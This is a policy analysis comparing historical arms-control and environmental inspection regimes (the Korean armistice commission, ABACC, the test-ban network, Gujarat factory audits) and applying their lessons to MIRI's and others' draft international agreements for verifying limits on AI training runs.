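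Arias had said the OPCW encourages "serious and professional" internal debate, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). The governments that were supposed to judge the finding, however, learned of this debate from leaks. The OPCW could have summarised the dissenting views in its final report and explained why it rejected them, without identifying anyone. Russia and Syria would probably still have rejected the finding. But other governments could have weighed the objections alongside the OPCW's reply, and the leaks would have done less damage.

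### The test-ban organisation's sensors

The test-ban treaty's organisation gives all the states that have signed the treaty its raw monitoring data as well as its own analysis. Its network is designed to have 337 facilities, about nine tenths of which are in operation. Its stations, which send their data to Vienna, detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and some sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A government that doubts the organisation's analysis can give the same recordings to its own seismologists.

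The organisation's analysts estimate when and where an event happened and how large it was. They can also screen out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves each state to make the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The organisation described the seismic events, and governments decided for themselves what had caused them.

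A seismogram may not be enough to reach those conclusions. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, so their recordings usually differ. But a large chemical explosion can look like a small nuclear one. Detecting radioactive gas can show that the explosion was nuclear, though the gas may leak out slowly or not at all. After North Korea's test in February 2013, the network took nearly eight weeks to detect any.

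An on-site inspection could look for such evidence. If the treaty were in force, any member could request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, based on the network's data, its own national technical means or both. The 51-state Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 states object, so a state whose allies only abstain is much more likely to avoid inspection under the test ban.

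The Director-General would choose up to 40 people from a list of experts, most of them nominated by governments. While on duty they would take instructions only from the organisation. Nationals of the accusing state or the inspected one could not join the team, although experts from their close allies could. Many would return to government laboratories afterwards, as UNSCOM's experts did. Their report would go to every member, and the Council would consider whether there had been a breach.

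Governments kept that decision for themselves partly because those with good sensors of their own did not want an international official to overrule their experts. The organisation benefits too, since it never has to accuse a member of testing a bomb, which gives governments less reason to attack it.

None of these inspections can happen yet. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission runs the sensors and the data centre, and has practised on-site inspections, including in a large exercise in Jordan in 2014. But there is no Executive Council, so nobody can order an inspection or make a collective compliance judgement.

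The network also depends on the states it monitors, because the host country normally operates the stations. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. The organisation's head said the stations' operators had reported communication problems. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that sharing the data was voluntary. Other governments could see that the data were missing but could not make Russia send them.

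Sharing raw data with all member governments would have made it harder to keep the Douma toxicologists' advice from them, but sharing is easiest when the data contain few secrets. A rival can learn little about a country from its seismic recordings, whereas a chemical company's production records or an AI developer's training logs could be very valuable to a rival. An AI inspectorate might be able to share readings of a data centre's electricity use with all its members. It could not share the training logs, so most governments would have to rely on what the inspectors reported about those logs.

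## Joint teams of rivals: Korea, and Brazil with Argentina

The OPCW and the test-ban organisation try to stop governments from giving orders to inspectors. Rival governments can instead accept that inspectors have loyalties and make people from both sides work together, so that each side can watch the other. The Korean armistice of July 1953 created such teams, but they stopped inspecting after less than three years. Argentina and Brazil founded a joint agency in 1991 that still inspects nuclear plants in both countries.

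### The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission

The armistice barred both sides from reinforcing their armies in Korea. They could replace soldiers one for one, up to 35,000 a month, and worn-out weapons piece for piece. The replacements had to pass through ten "ports of entry", five in the North and five in the South, some of which were railway towns. The American-led United Nations Command had wanted inspectors to go anywhere at any time, but North Korea and China refused.

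The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had the job of checking the traffic. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both allies of the Soviet Union. According to U.S. Forces Korea's *Armistice Agreement*, a country counted as neutral if its combat troops had not fought in Korea, so Sweden qualified even though it had sent the South a field hospital.

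Each of the four governments appointed one senior officer to the Commission. These four directed 20 teams. Each team had at least four officers, half from each pair of countries. Ten teams lived at the ports of entry, while ten mobile teams waited at Panmunjom, on the ceasefire line, to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Officially, the teams took orders from the Commission alone. But the Commission could act only when equal numbers from the two pairs were present, and the armistice provided no way to break a tie.

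The Commission sent its findings to another joint body, the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each of the opposing sides and no chairman. Even a unanimous finding therefore went to a body where the accused side held half the seats.

The members' governments also took a close interest in the Commission. In December 1955 the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, Ivanov (1955), told North Korea's foreign minister that the Polish government favoured a Swedish and Swiss plan to reorganise it. Washington was pressing the Swiss and Swedes "vigorously", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. These papers concern the Commission's future, so they do not prove that any government dictated the vote on a particular inspection. But the members repeatedly split into the same two pairs in disputes, which would be surprising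 if the four officers had each judged the evidence independently.

### Empty stations in the North, busy docks in the South

*Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* (Jonsson, 2009) draws on accounts by Swedes and Swiss who served on the teams. It has much less material from Poles and Czechoslovaks, so their side of these quarrels comes mainly from their opponents.

The Swedes and Swiss called themselves "supervised supervisors". In the North, inspectors had to announce a visit to a railway station up to two hours ahead. Colonel Paul Wakker, who headed the Swiss delegation in 1953 and 1954, reported that the station was usually empty when they arrived, though they could hear heavy rail traffic before and afterwards. If a train was there, the Polish and Czechoslovak officers refused to search it because the stationmaster had said it carried no military equipment. At Manpo, trains from China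 passed through a looping tunnel before they reached the inspectors, and crews could have unloaded them on the way. A Swedish officer at Chongjin could not check whether the airfield had a usable runway.

The South was more open at first. About 80 tons of goods a day came through the port of Pusan alone, so the teams relied on the UN Command's figures and checked shipments at random. But Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, found the UN Command notoriously careless about reporting what it brought in and took out. From 14 April 1954, inspectors in the South faced restrictions like those in the North. They no longer saw original documents and had to apply before checking anything. A Swiss lieutenant, Gottfried Weilenmann, thought the UN Command had never much wanted inspections and had protested only feebly about the North.

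### How investigations stalled

The first investigations ended in disagreement. In August 1953 the northern side complained that the UN Command had obstructed Red Cross workers at three prisoner-of-war camps. Three mobile teams left the next day to investigate. The Poles and Czechoslovaks upheld the complaint, the Swedes and Swiss rejected it, and the two sides submitted separate reports. In September a Swedish member came across 318 crates at Pusan containing 106 grenade throwers that the Americans had not reported. The Swedes and Swiss concluded that the weapons had arrived before the armistice, the Poles and Czechoslovaks disagreed, and the Commission again produced no joint report.

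On 12 October the UN Command asked for a team to visit the airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border. It had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters, packed in containers, after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members argued that a side could refuse such a visit, and objected to the wording of the request. When the team arrived on 15 October, its hosts drove it around the airfield for 25 minutes. The Swedes and Swiss saw camouflaged aircraft, but the hosts would not let them look closely or read the flight logs, which might have shown when the planes arrived. After days of argument the team toured the whole airfield and found nothing more.

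The Czechoslovak members then proposed reporting that the planes had been there since the war. The Swedes and Swiss replied that only the logs could clear North Korea. The Commission sent no report.

Later requests seldom got that far. Under the armistice, the senior officer of either side could request an investigation, and the Commission was supposed to carry it out without delay. In practice, the members voted on whether to send a team, and a two-two tie stopped it. The Polish and Czechoslovak delegations blocked six requests for inspections in the North between 29 November 1953 and 12 February 1954. Paul Mohn, a Swedish general on the Commission, asked his colleagues whether a side now had to admit a violation before anyone could investigate it.

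The northern side also had complaints. The Polish member accused the UN Command of turning the Commission into one of its own institutions, and in February 1954 North Korea and China announced that they would allow no more investigations based on "defamatory accusations". The UN Command maintained that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers were protecting the North and spying in the South. By 1956 it was also complaining that the North had filed 162 reports on weapons and equipment, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969 in the same period. It said it had cooperated fully with the inspectors, and did not mention the restrictions in the South.

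### The withdrawal of 1956

In May 1955 the Commission proposed cutting the fixed teams on each side from five to three, and suggested staffing the remaining teams from two countries instead of four, according to Dodis (1955), a database of Swiss diplomatic papers. The UN Command agreed to the cut in August. In October the Swedes and Swiss proposed moving every team back to the Demilitarized Zone between the two armies. The northern side offered instead to keep one team on each side.

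The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records that American officials told their Korean War allies that the Swiss and Swedes would not leave without the consent of both sides. The officials planned to stop the inspections in the South anyway. They argued that the northern side's violations entitled the UN Command to suspend its own obligations for as long as the violations continued. Belgium opposed any unilateral step that appeared to depart from the armistice, and the Dutch representative thought some kind of control should continue.

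On 31 May the UN Command announced it was suspending the inspections in the South. All four members of the Commission agreed to a provisional withdrawal, and the last teams from both halves of Korea reached Panmunjom on 12 June. Under the armistice, the commanders of both sides had to agree to any amendment.

The UN Command also had a military motive for expelling the inspectors. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, reports that the UN commander had asked in January 1955 for the Commission to be abolished because it obstructed his military activities. In June 1957 the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, and the South Korean historian Kim Bo-Young argues that it had expelled the inspectors to prepare for weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The deadlock gave the UN Command a strong case against the teams, but the Command might have wanted them gone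 even if they had worked well.

The Commission stayed at Panmunjom without its inspectors. By the late 1950s both sides had come to value it as a sign that the armistice still held.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil were both enriching uranium outside the IAEA's safeguards, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that they did.

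ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that the agency's inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry between missions, rather than full-time for ABACC. Their government nominates them, ABACC's Commission appoints them, and its Secretariat calls them up for particular inspections. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors inspect plants in each other's countries.

The Secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian members, and its two top officers, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, swap roles every year. It evaluates the inspection results and decides whether they contain evidence of a breach. For 2024 it concluded that both countries had kept their commitments. A Commission with two members from each country supervises the Secretariat.

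In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors and safeguarded 75 facilities. It carried out 119 inspections that year, compared with 112 in 2024 and 108 in 2023. In 2024 the Secretariat used 27 of its 53 Brazilian inspectors and 28 of its 47 Argentine inspectors. They took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and collected 49 samples of nuclear material. Seventeen of that year's inspections were unannounced. Ten new Argentine inspectors took the agency's general course in October 2026.

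An ABACC inspector depends on their home country for a job and a nomination, much as UNSCOM's borrowed experts did. But an Argentine engineer who wants to please the Argentine government has no obvious reason to hide a Brazilian violation. The engineer may have a reason to exaggerate one, though a Brazilian engineer could do the same at an Argentine plant.

### The IAEA's second check

Other countries worry instead that Argentina and Brazil could agree to go easy on each other if both wanted to hide something. The IAEA guards against this. Since March 1994 it has inspected nuclear material in the two countries under an agreement with both governments and ABACC, and it reports its own conclusions to its own Board.

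In the earlier example with invented figures, outsiders suspected a 30% chance that inspectors had orders to report no violation, and a clean report still left a 4.0% chance of a violation. A second inspectorate that has the same error rates, takes no such orders and makes its mistakes independently would reduce that chance to about 0.4% if it also reported no violation.

But the IAEA's check is not fully independent. To avoid duplicating work, the two agencies share surveillance and measuring equipment, and ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint inspections. A faulty shared camera could mislead both agencies. In December 2025, six inspectors from each agency also trained together on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC 2025). If the calculation assumes that both inspectorates make exactly the same honest mistakes, two clean reports leave a 1.1% chance of a violation. That is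 no better than one report from inspectors whom nobody suspects, but having two reports still removes the doubt about orders.

### What might explain the difference

Neither country can outvote the other on ABACC's Commission either, so equal votes cannot be the whole explanation. What the members vote on may matter more. In Korea, two members could keep a team from leaving Panmunjom, whereas ABACC's Secretariat calls up the inspectors itself and works through an annual plan, which it completed in 2024.

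It is harder to assess who directed inspectors during a mission. In both systems, inspectors on duty answered to a common body, at least on paper. ABACC has a standing staff to organise the work, whereas the Korean teams answered to four officers who disagreed with one another.

The two systems also staffed inspections differently. In Korea, each side had chosen the countries that supplied half of every team, so some of the inspectors who checked it were friendly to it. No Argentines serve on the ABACC teams that inspect Argentina's plants, which removes one way of obstructing an inspection from inside the team.

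A better voting rule would not have saved the Korean inspections by itself. Even when the team reached Uiju, its hosts refused to show it the logs. An all-Swedish team would have found the same empty stations, and Grafström thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

The political conditions also differed. The two sides in Korea had stopped fighting without making peace, and both were rearming. Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants before ABACC existed. Good relations could explain both why the two governments agreed to such cooperative rules and why ABACC has lasted. The IAEA has also been checking the results for all but the first few years, so ABACC's record does not show how well it would have done alone.

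Two cases are too few to separate the effects of politics, the outside check and the way each system organised its teams. ABACC has also had an easier test than the Korean commission, which faced accusations within weeks. ABACC does not appear ever to have accused either country of a violation, so its evenly divided Commission has not had to decide what to do about one.

### A rule for disagreement

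Whatever the main cause, the Korean case shows that any member of a joint team can block a finding if its government orders it to withhold agreement. Outsiders therefore learn little when the team reports nothing, but they can learn a great deal when it reports a violation. If a Polish officer had signed a report that North Korea was smuggling in fighter aircraft, few governments would have doubted it.

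The armistice had a weak rule for handling disagreement. Individual inspectors could submit their own reports, but these counted as "information only". The Military Armistice Commission could not take final action on a team's report until the four neutral members had evaluated it, and those members were usually split.

A stronger rule would require a team to be sent whenever either side asked, without a vote. It would also set a date for releasing the report, whether or not everyone had signed it. The inspectors would first list the measurements they agreed on and anything their hosts had refused to show them. Each inspector could then explain how they disagreed with the others about what the facts meant. At Uiju, all the inspectors might have agreed that their hosts had withheld the flight logs, and disagreed only about whether that mattered.

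A government could still order its inspectors to dispute everything, and outsiders would learn little from a report that always split the same way, beyond who had appointed each inspector. But the order would no longer suppress what the other inspectors had seen. American and Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty avoided the problem because each side reported on its own inspections. Written dissent helps less when a joint body has to give permission. If American and Chinese officials had to approve a training run together, either side could still stop the run by refusing to sign.

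## Draft AI agreements and who their inspectors would answer to

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement would require that pair of signatures before many training runs could begin. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group which argues that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. MIRI's governance team wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an example of how governments could halt work on such systems, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the team drafted a bilateral agreement, which other countries would join later, because the United States and China lead in AI by a substantial margin.

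### A council of two

The draft sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China, and it acts only when its members agree. The technical body tracks chips, updates the rules and collects information. The Council adopts the budget, which its members pay for, and appoints the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once. It can also recall the Director-General.

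Because these decisions need consensus, the United States could not remove a Director-General over China's objection the way it removed José Bustani from the OPCW, by winning a vote. But either government alone could refuse a second term or hold up the budget. At the IAEA, doing either would take 12 of the Board's 35 members. The draft has no rule for who would run the technical body if the two governments could not agree on a successor.

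The article on these institutions also lacks the ban on outside instructions that covers staff at the IAEA and the OPCW. MIRI leaves many details to unwritten annexes, which could include such a ban. Without one, an American or Chinese employee of the technical body could take orders from their own government without breaking any rule in the article.

### Two signatures for a training run

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are legal, but the developer's government must first report them to the technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the site to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse or demand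 changes. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site.

Both thresholds are low. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used more than ten times the permitted maximum. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, would pass the lower threshold in under three hours. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would pass it in about a week. MIRI compares a cluster of sixteen to one at a well-funded university lab. So the two governments would need to send inspectors to many ordinary research projects or leave the researchers waiting. The technical body could reduce this burden by presuming approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology.

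A Chinese inspector's signature on an American run would be good evidence that the run followed the rules, since China would have no obvious reason to overlook an American violation. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the inspector might have found a forbidden method or might have orders to delay a competitor, and the draft does not require inspectors to give reasons. If inspectors had to write down what was wrong with the code, the technical body could check the objection.

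During a run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. On a literal reading, China could prevent an American run from starting but could not keep it paused if the United States vetoed the pause.

### Inspecting a suspected site

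Any country in the agreement could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. During those hours, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

However, the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule, so that one vote, rather than 31 out of 41, would stop an inspection. The inspected party must also approve the inspectors, though the technical body would keep lists of approved names for this purpose.

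A power that blocked an inspection would look suspicious, which might deter it from doing so. How suspicious it would look depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of suspected sites hide a violation and that a government with something to hide always refuses. If innocent governments refuse 5% of the time, the chance of a violation after a refusal is 69%. If they refuse 20% of the time, because their data centres also do secret military work, the chance is 36%. An AI agreement seems more likely to face the second case, since the same chips can serve a weapons laboratory and a chatbot. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, and MIRI concedes that unequal treatment might look unfair.

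The other power could act despite the refusal if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence. The draft would let it take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. It should normally try sanctions and other measures first, and it would have to publish a statement of its reasons and targets. The Council would review the action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the government that ordered the action could presumably block a finding against itself.

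So each power would in effect judge compliance for itself, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. The last resort under that treaty was withdrawal, but here it could be an air strike on a data centre, which other governments would have to decide whether to support or condemn. If there had been no inspection, they would have little evidence beyond the attacker's statement and the victim's denial.

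### What the other members would get

Countries that joined later would have much less say. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors, even if France had no inspector at any American or Chinese site. The Council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members. It could also invite countries of its choice to its discussions and show them sensitive information. MIRI leaves room for the Council to grow and says the countries involved would have to negotiate its membership.

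According to the draft, most states would probably join anyway, because members could keep using large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would face export controls and possibly sanctions. These incentives might be enough to make a country sign, but they would not give it a reason to believe an American report about China or a Chinese report about the United States.

### Sharing everything with two governments

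Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, built on their intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced, including inspection results.

This rule is hard to reconcile with several others in the same text. After a challenge inspection, for example, inspectors must protect the host's secrets and pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. They could follow both rules by discarding everything else before they report. But nobody can be sure during a visit what will turn out to be pertinent, and an inspector who kept full notes in case of a dispute might have to hand them to both governments.

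The technical body can demand copies of a model's checkpoints, including the finished model, which is the most valuable thing a developer has. Under another article, governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not explain which article takes precedence.

The danger is greatest for informants. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai tells the technical body about a secret training run. One paragraph of the draft requires the body to protect the engineer's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give the Chinese government, unfiltered, all the information it receives that bears on compliance. Under the same rule, the body would have to give Beijing any American intelligence about a hidden Chinese site, and Beijing might work out where it came from. MIRI acknowledges in its notes that intelligence services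 will share what they know only if the technical body can protect their methods. Unless the rule had exceptions, Washington and Beijing would probably both withhold their best evidence.

All three conflicts are drafting problems that negotiators could fix with a few exceptions. But each exception would let the technical body decide what to withhold from the two powers. The two powers would then have to trust its judgement, which the rule against filtering seems meant to avoid.

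### MIRI's case for national verification

MIRI relies on national efforts mainly because it thinks the United States and China would insist on reaching conclusions through their own analysis. They would spy on each other even if an agreement gave the job to an international body, so the draft is meant to make use of what they would do anyway. Two separate efforts also provide some redundancy if the technical body misses something.

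MIRI also doubts that an international body could do the work alone. Finding hidden data centres takes satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, and MIRI argues that giving an international organisation enough of these to reassure governments would be unprecedented. It sees little need to oblige governments to watch each other, because fear of superintelligence would be reason enough for them to do so. It keeps the Council small so that the rules can change quickly as the technology changes. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower a threshold for up to 30 days without waiting for the Council.

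MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany together despite Churchill's lifelong hatred of communism, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. In the essay's scenario, one of the two powers has become fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. The essay acknowledges that the threat might not look clear, external or beatable to everybody.

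The comparison explains why two rivals might sign, but it is a weaker guide to inspection. The wartime allies had a common enemy outside the alliance, whereas the most likely violators of an AI agreement would include the two governments on the Council. If both were sincerely afraid of superintelligence, their vetoes would do little harm, but inspectors would also be less necessary. The vetoes would matter most if one government stopped believing in the danger, or decided that it could manage the danger and win.

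MIRI's claim that the two powers would want their own evidence is better supported, because states with good satellites and seismologists have wanted the same under earlier treaties. But satellites reveal little about what a data centre computes, so American and Chinese analysts would depend heavily on data from sites the agreement had opened to them. If both efforts used the same faulty logs, they could make the same mistake, much as a broken camera could mislead both ABACC and the IAEA.

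### An earlier draft with an international agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds and much of the same wording. But it assigns inspection to an International Superintelligence Agency with its own officials. Under Article VII, the agency continuously checks on site how data centres use their chips, and under Article X, its officials carry out challenge inspections.

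| Question | Website draft | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Who appoints and recalls the head? | The Council, by a two-thirds majority | The Council, by consensus |
| Who pays? | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |
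| Who approves runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP? | The agency; no reply within 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A majority of the Council | Every member of the Council |
| Who hears about declared runs? | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who supplies auditors inside high-risk organisations? | The agency | The United States and China |

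The website draft is undated, but it probably came before the November 2025 version with the two-member Council. MIRI's announcement of the November version mentions a seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that had discussed an earlier version. The speaker in that talk referred to the book as "coming out soon", and the book appeared in September 2025.

The announcement does not explain why the team dropped the agency, and MIRI's notes defend the new structure without comparing it to the old one. The notes do show a change of model, however. The website's notes on the institutions refer to the OPCW and the IAEA, whereas the November notes begin with the INF and START treaties, which left verification to the two sides. *The Coalition* also argues against thinking of the agreement mainly as a nonproliferation treaty, the kind the IAEA serves. Most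 likely, the team came to see the two leading powers' support as the hardest thing to get and redesigned the inspections to suit them, but this is an inference.

The website draft would do more for countries other than China and the United States. Eight of the Council's 15 members could send inspectors to a Chinese or American site, and no government would have a veto. If the agency found that a declared run broke the treaty, it would have to give every member enough information to judge for itself. Until then, it would keep its information about the run confidential, so an honest developer would have less to fear from inspection.

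Washington and Beijing would like it less for the same reasons. Each would have to accept the agency's silence as evidence that the other's declared runs were legal. Britain, France and Russia would have permanent seats, and ten votes would be enough to dismiss the head of the agency. The inspected state would still have to approve the inspectors, so a government that lost the vote could try to delay the team by rejecting proposed inspectors. The website draft's article on institutions, like its successor's, does not forbid staff to take instructions from governments.

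### Other designs for an inspectorate

The idea of an agency is older than either draft. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* described as promising a proposal for an international organisation to oversee a moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of computing power. Belfield's IAEA for AI is a similar idea. Like the IAEA, it would probably produce respected measurements and face disputes over what they mean.

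Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation instead of expanding the IAEA's role. They would model its institutions on the OPCW, which has long experience working with industry, and its monitoring on the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network. A permanent system would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and additional visits when the data looked odd or a member asked.

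The most original part of their plan is an automatic trigger. If monitoring showed a large enough anomaly, an inspection would follow without any government having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI verification cannot depend on a state's willingness to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. The trigger would also avoid the tied votes that kept inspectors in Korea from leaving Panmunjom.

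It would move the argument earlier, to when governments decide what counts as an anomaly. If the network watched 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, inspectors would have 120 false alarms to investigate every year. Governments would then press for a less sensitive trigger, which could miss real violations. The trigger would also depend on data from the countries it monitors, and they could stop sending it, as Russian stations did in 2019. Missing data would therefore have to count as an anomaly too.

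Difficulty hiring experts could undermine any permanent inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An agency that could not match those salaries might borrow experts from governments or AI companies, and its inspectors' careers would then depend on somebody else, as they did at UNSCOM. Under MIRI's design, the American and Chinese governments, rather than the agency, would have to compete with AI companies on pay.

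Under Daley's proposed bargain, training runs would be declared and monitored but not capped. Verification would fall between a national system and an independent agency. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and data-centre operators to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A technical secretariat governed jointly by the United States and China would receive only specified records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something seemed wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

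Daley worries most that verification can become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about its compliance, so the other government demands more access, which makes the first more afraid of spying. He therefore wants a "filterable" system. Its channels should carry evidence of compliance and as little else as possible, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

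This is close to the opposite of MIRI's rule, which would give both powers all the technical body's information so that neither has to trust the body. Daley would limit the information to keep the body from threatening either power. His approach looks more likely to persuade a government to open its data centres, but it gives the other power's analysts less to work with. He admits that nobody knows whether filtering would hold up against a determined state. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which falls far short of protecting a whole inspection system.

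Joint government also leaves the Korean problem unsolved. Daley does not explain what the secretariat would do if it asked for access to a Chinese site and its Chinese governors objected. Advance agreement on breaches would help only once inspectors had the evidence. He suggests that experts from both sides start testing verification methods together before there is a treaty, as scientists did for two decades before the nuclear test ban, though he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. Officials who had seen the same test results might find it harder to dismiss a later finding as a trick.

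### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are not negotiating any of these designs in public. The incident channel, the dialogue planned for November 2026 and the Shenzhen statement on military AI do not limit training or provide for inspections. An inspector would also find it very hard to check a promise about military decisions.

MIRI's draft outlines a hypothetical path to its agreement, starting with steps of this kind. The two leaders would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI. Their governments would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential lists of their data centres' locations and capacities. They would test verification methods together and negotiate limits only after that.

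The incident channel resembles part of the second stage. Exchanging lists would be a larger step, because inspectors need declarations to check. American and Soviet teams checked such declarations in 1988. The United States and China have not announced a similar exchange for AI chips.

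## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment and the evaluators inside AI companies

UNSCOM, the IAEA and the Korean teams differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate how the inspectors' pay affected their findings. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to isolating that effect, although it involved factory auditors instead of arms inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories and left the old system in place at others.

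### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the air, and sent their report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

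The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. But a factory could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

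The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each of the 233 had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool of research money. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

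In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings put a plant within the legal limit when the repeat measurement put it above. Many of these false readings were just under the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest auditor because the regulator saved its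 harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

### What the trial can and cannot separate

The comparison shows the effect of the whole package but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central pay and repeat measurements together. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but that evidence doesn't come from a randomized comparison.

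They also argue that the parts depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, better-paid auditors could still have taken bribes. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have gained from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally checked their readings. Assigned auditors whose fees were too low could not have afforded the laboratory work. An inspectorate that copied only the central pool could therefore get much less than the 80% improvement.

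The design does rule out another explanation, that the new system attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants where they had been assigned and paid from the pool than at the plants they audited under the old system. Hiring people of integrity, as the IAEA's Statute requires, may not be enough if their employer gains from a particular result.

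### Why states are harder to audit than factories

Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity. No authority has that kind of power over the United States or China. Either country could also avoid inspections by leaving a treaty, an option the factories did not have.

The auditors were also biased in only one direction, reporting too little pollution because they wanted to please the factory. National inspectors work for a rival of the inspected party and may be tempted to overreport violations. The trial did not test how to prevent such false accusations. It most closely resembles a case in which a state or company hires its own checkers and offers their report to everyone else.

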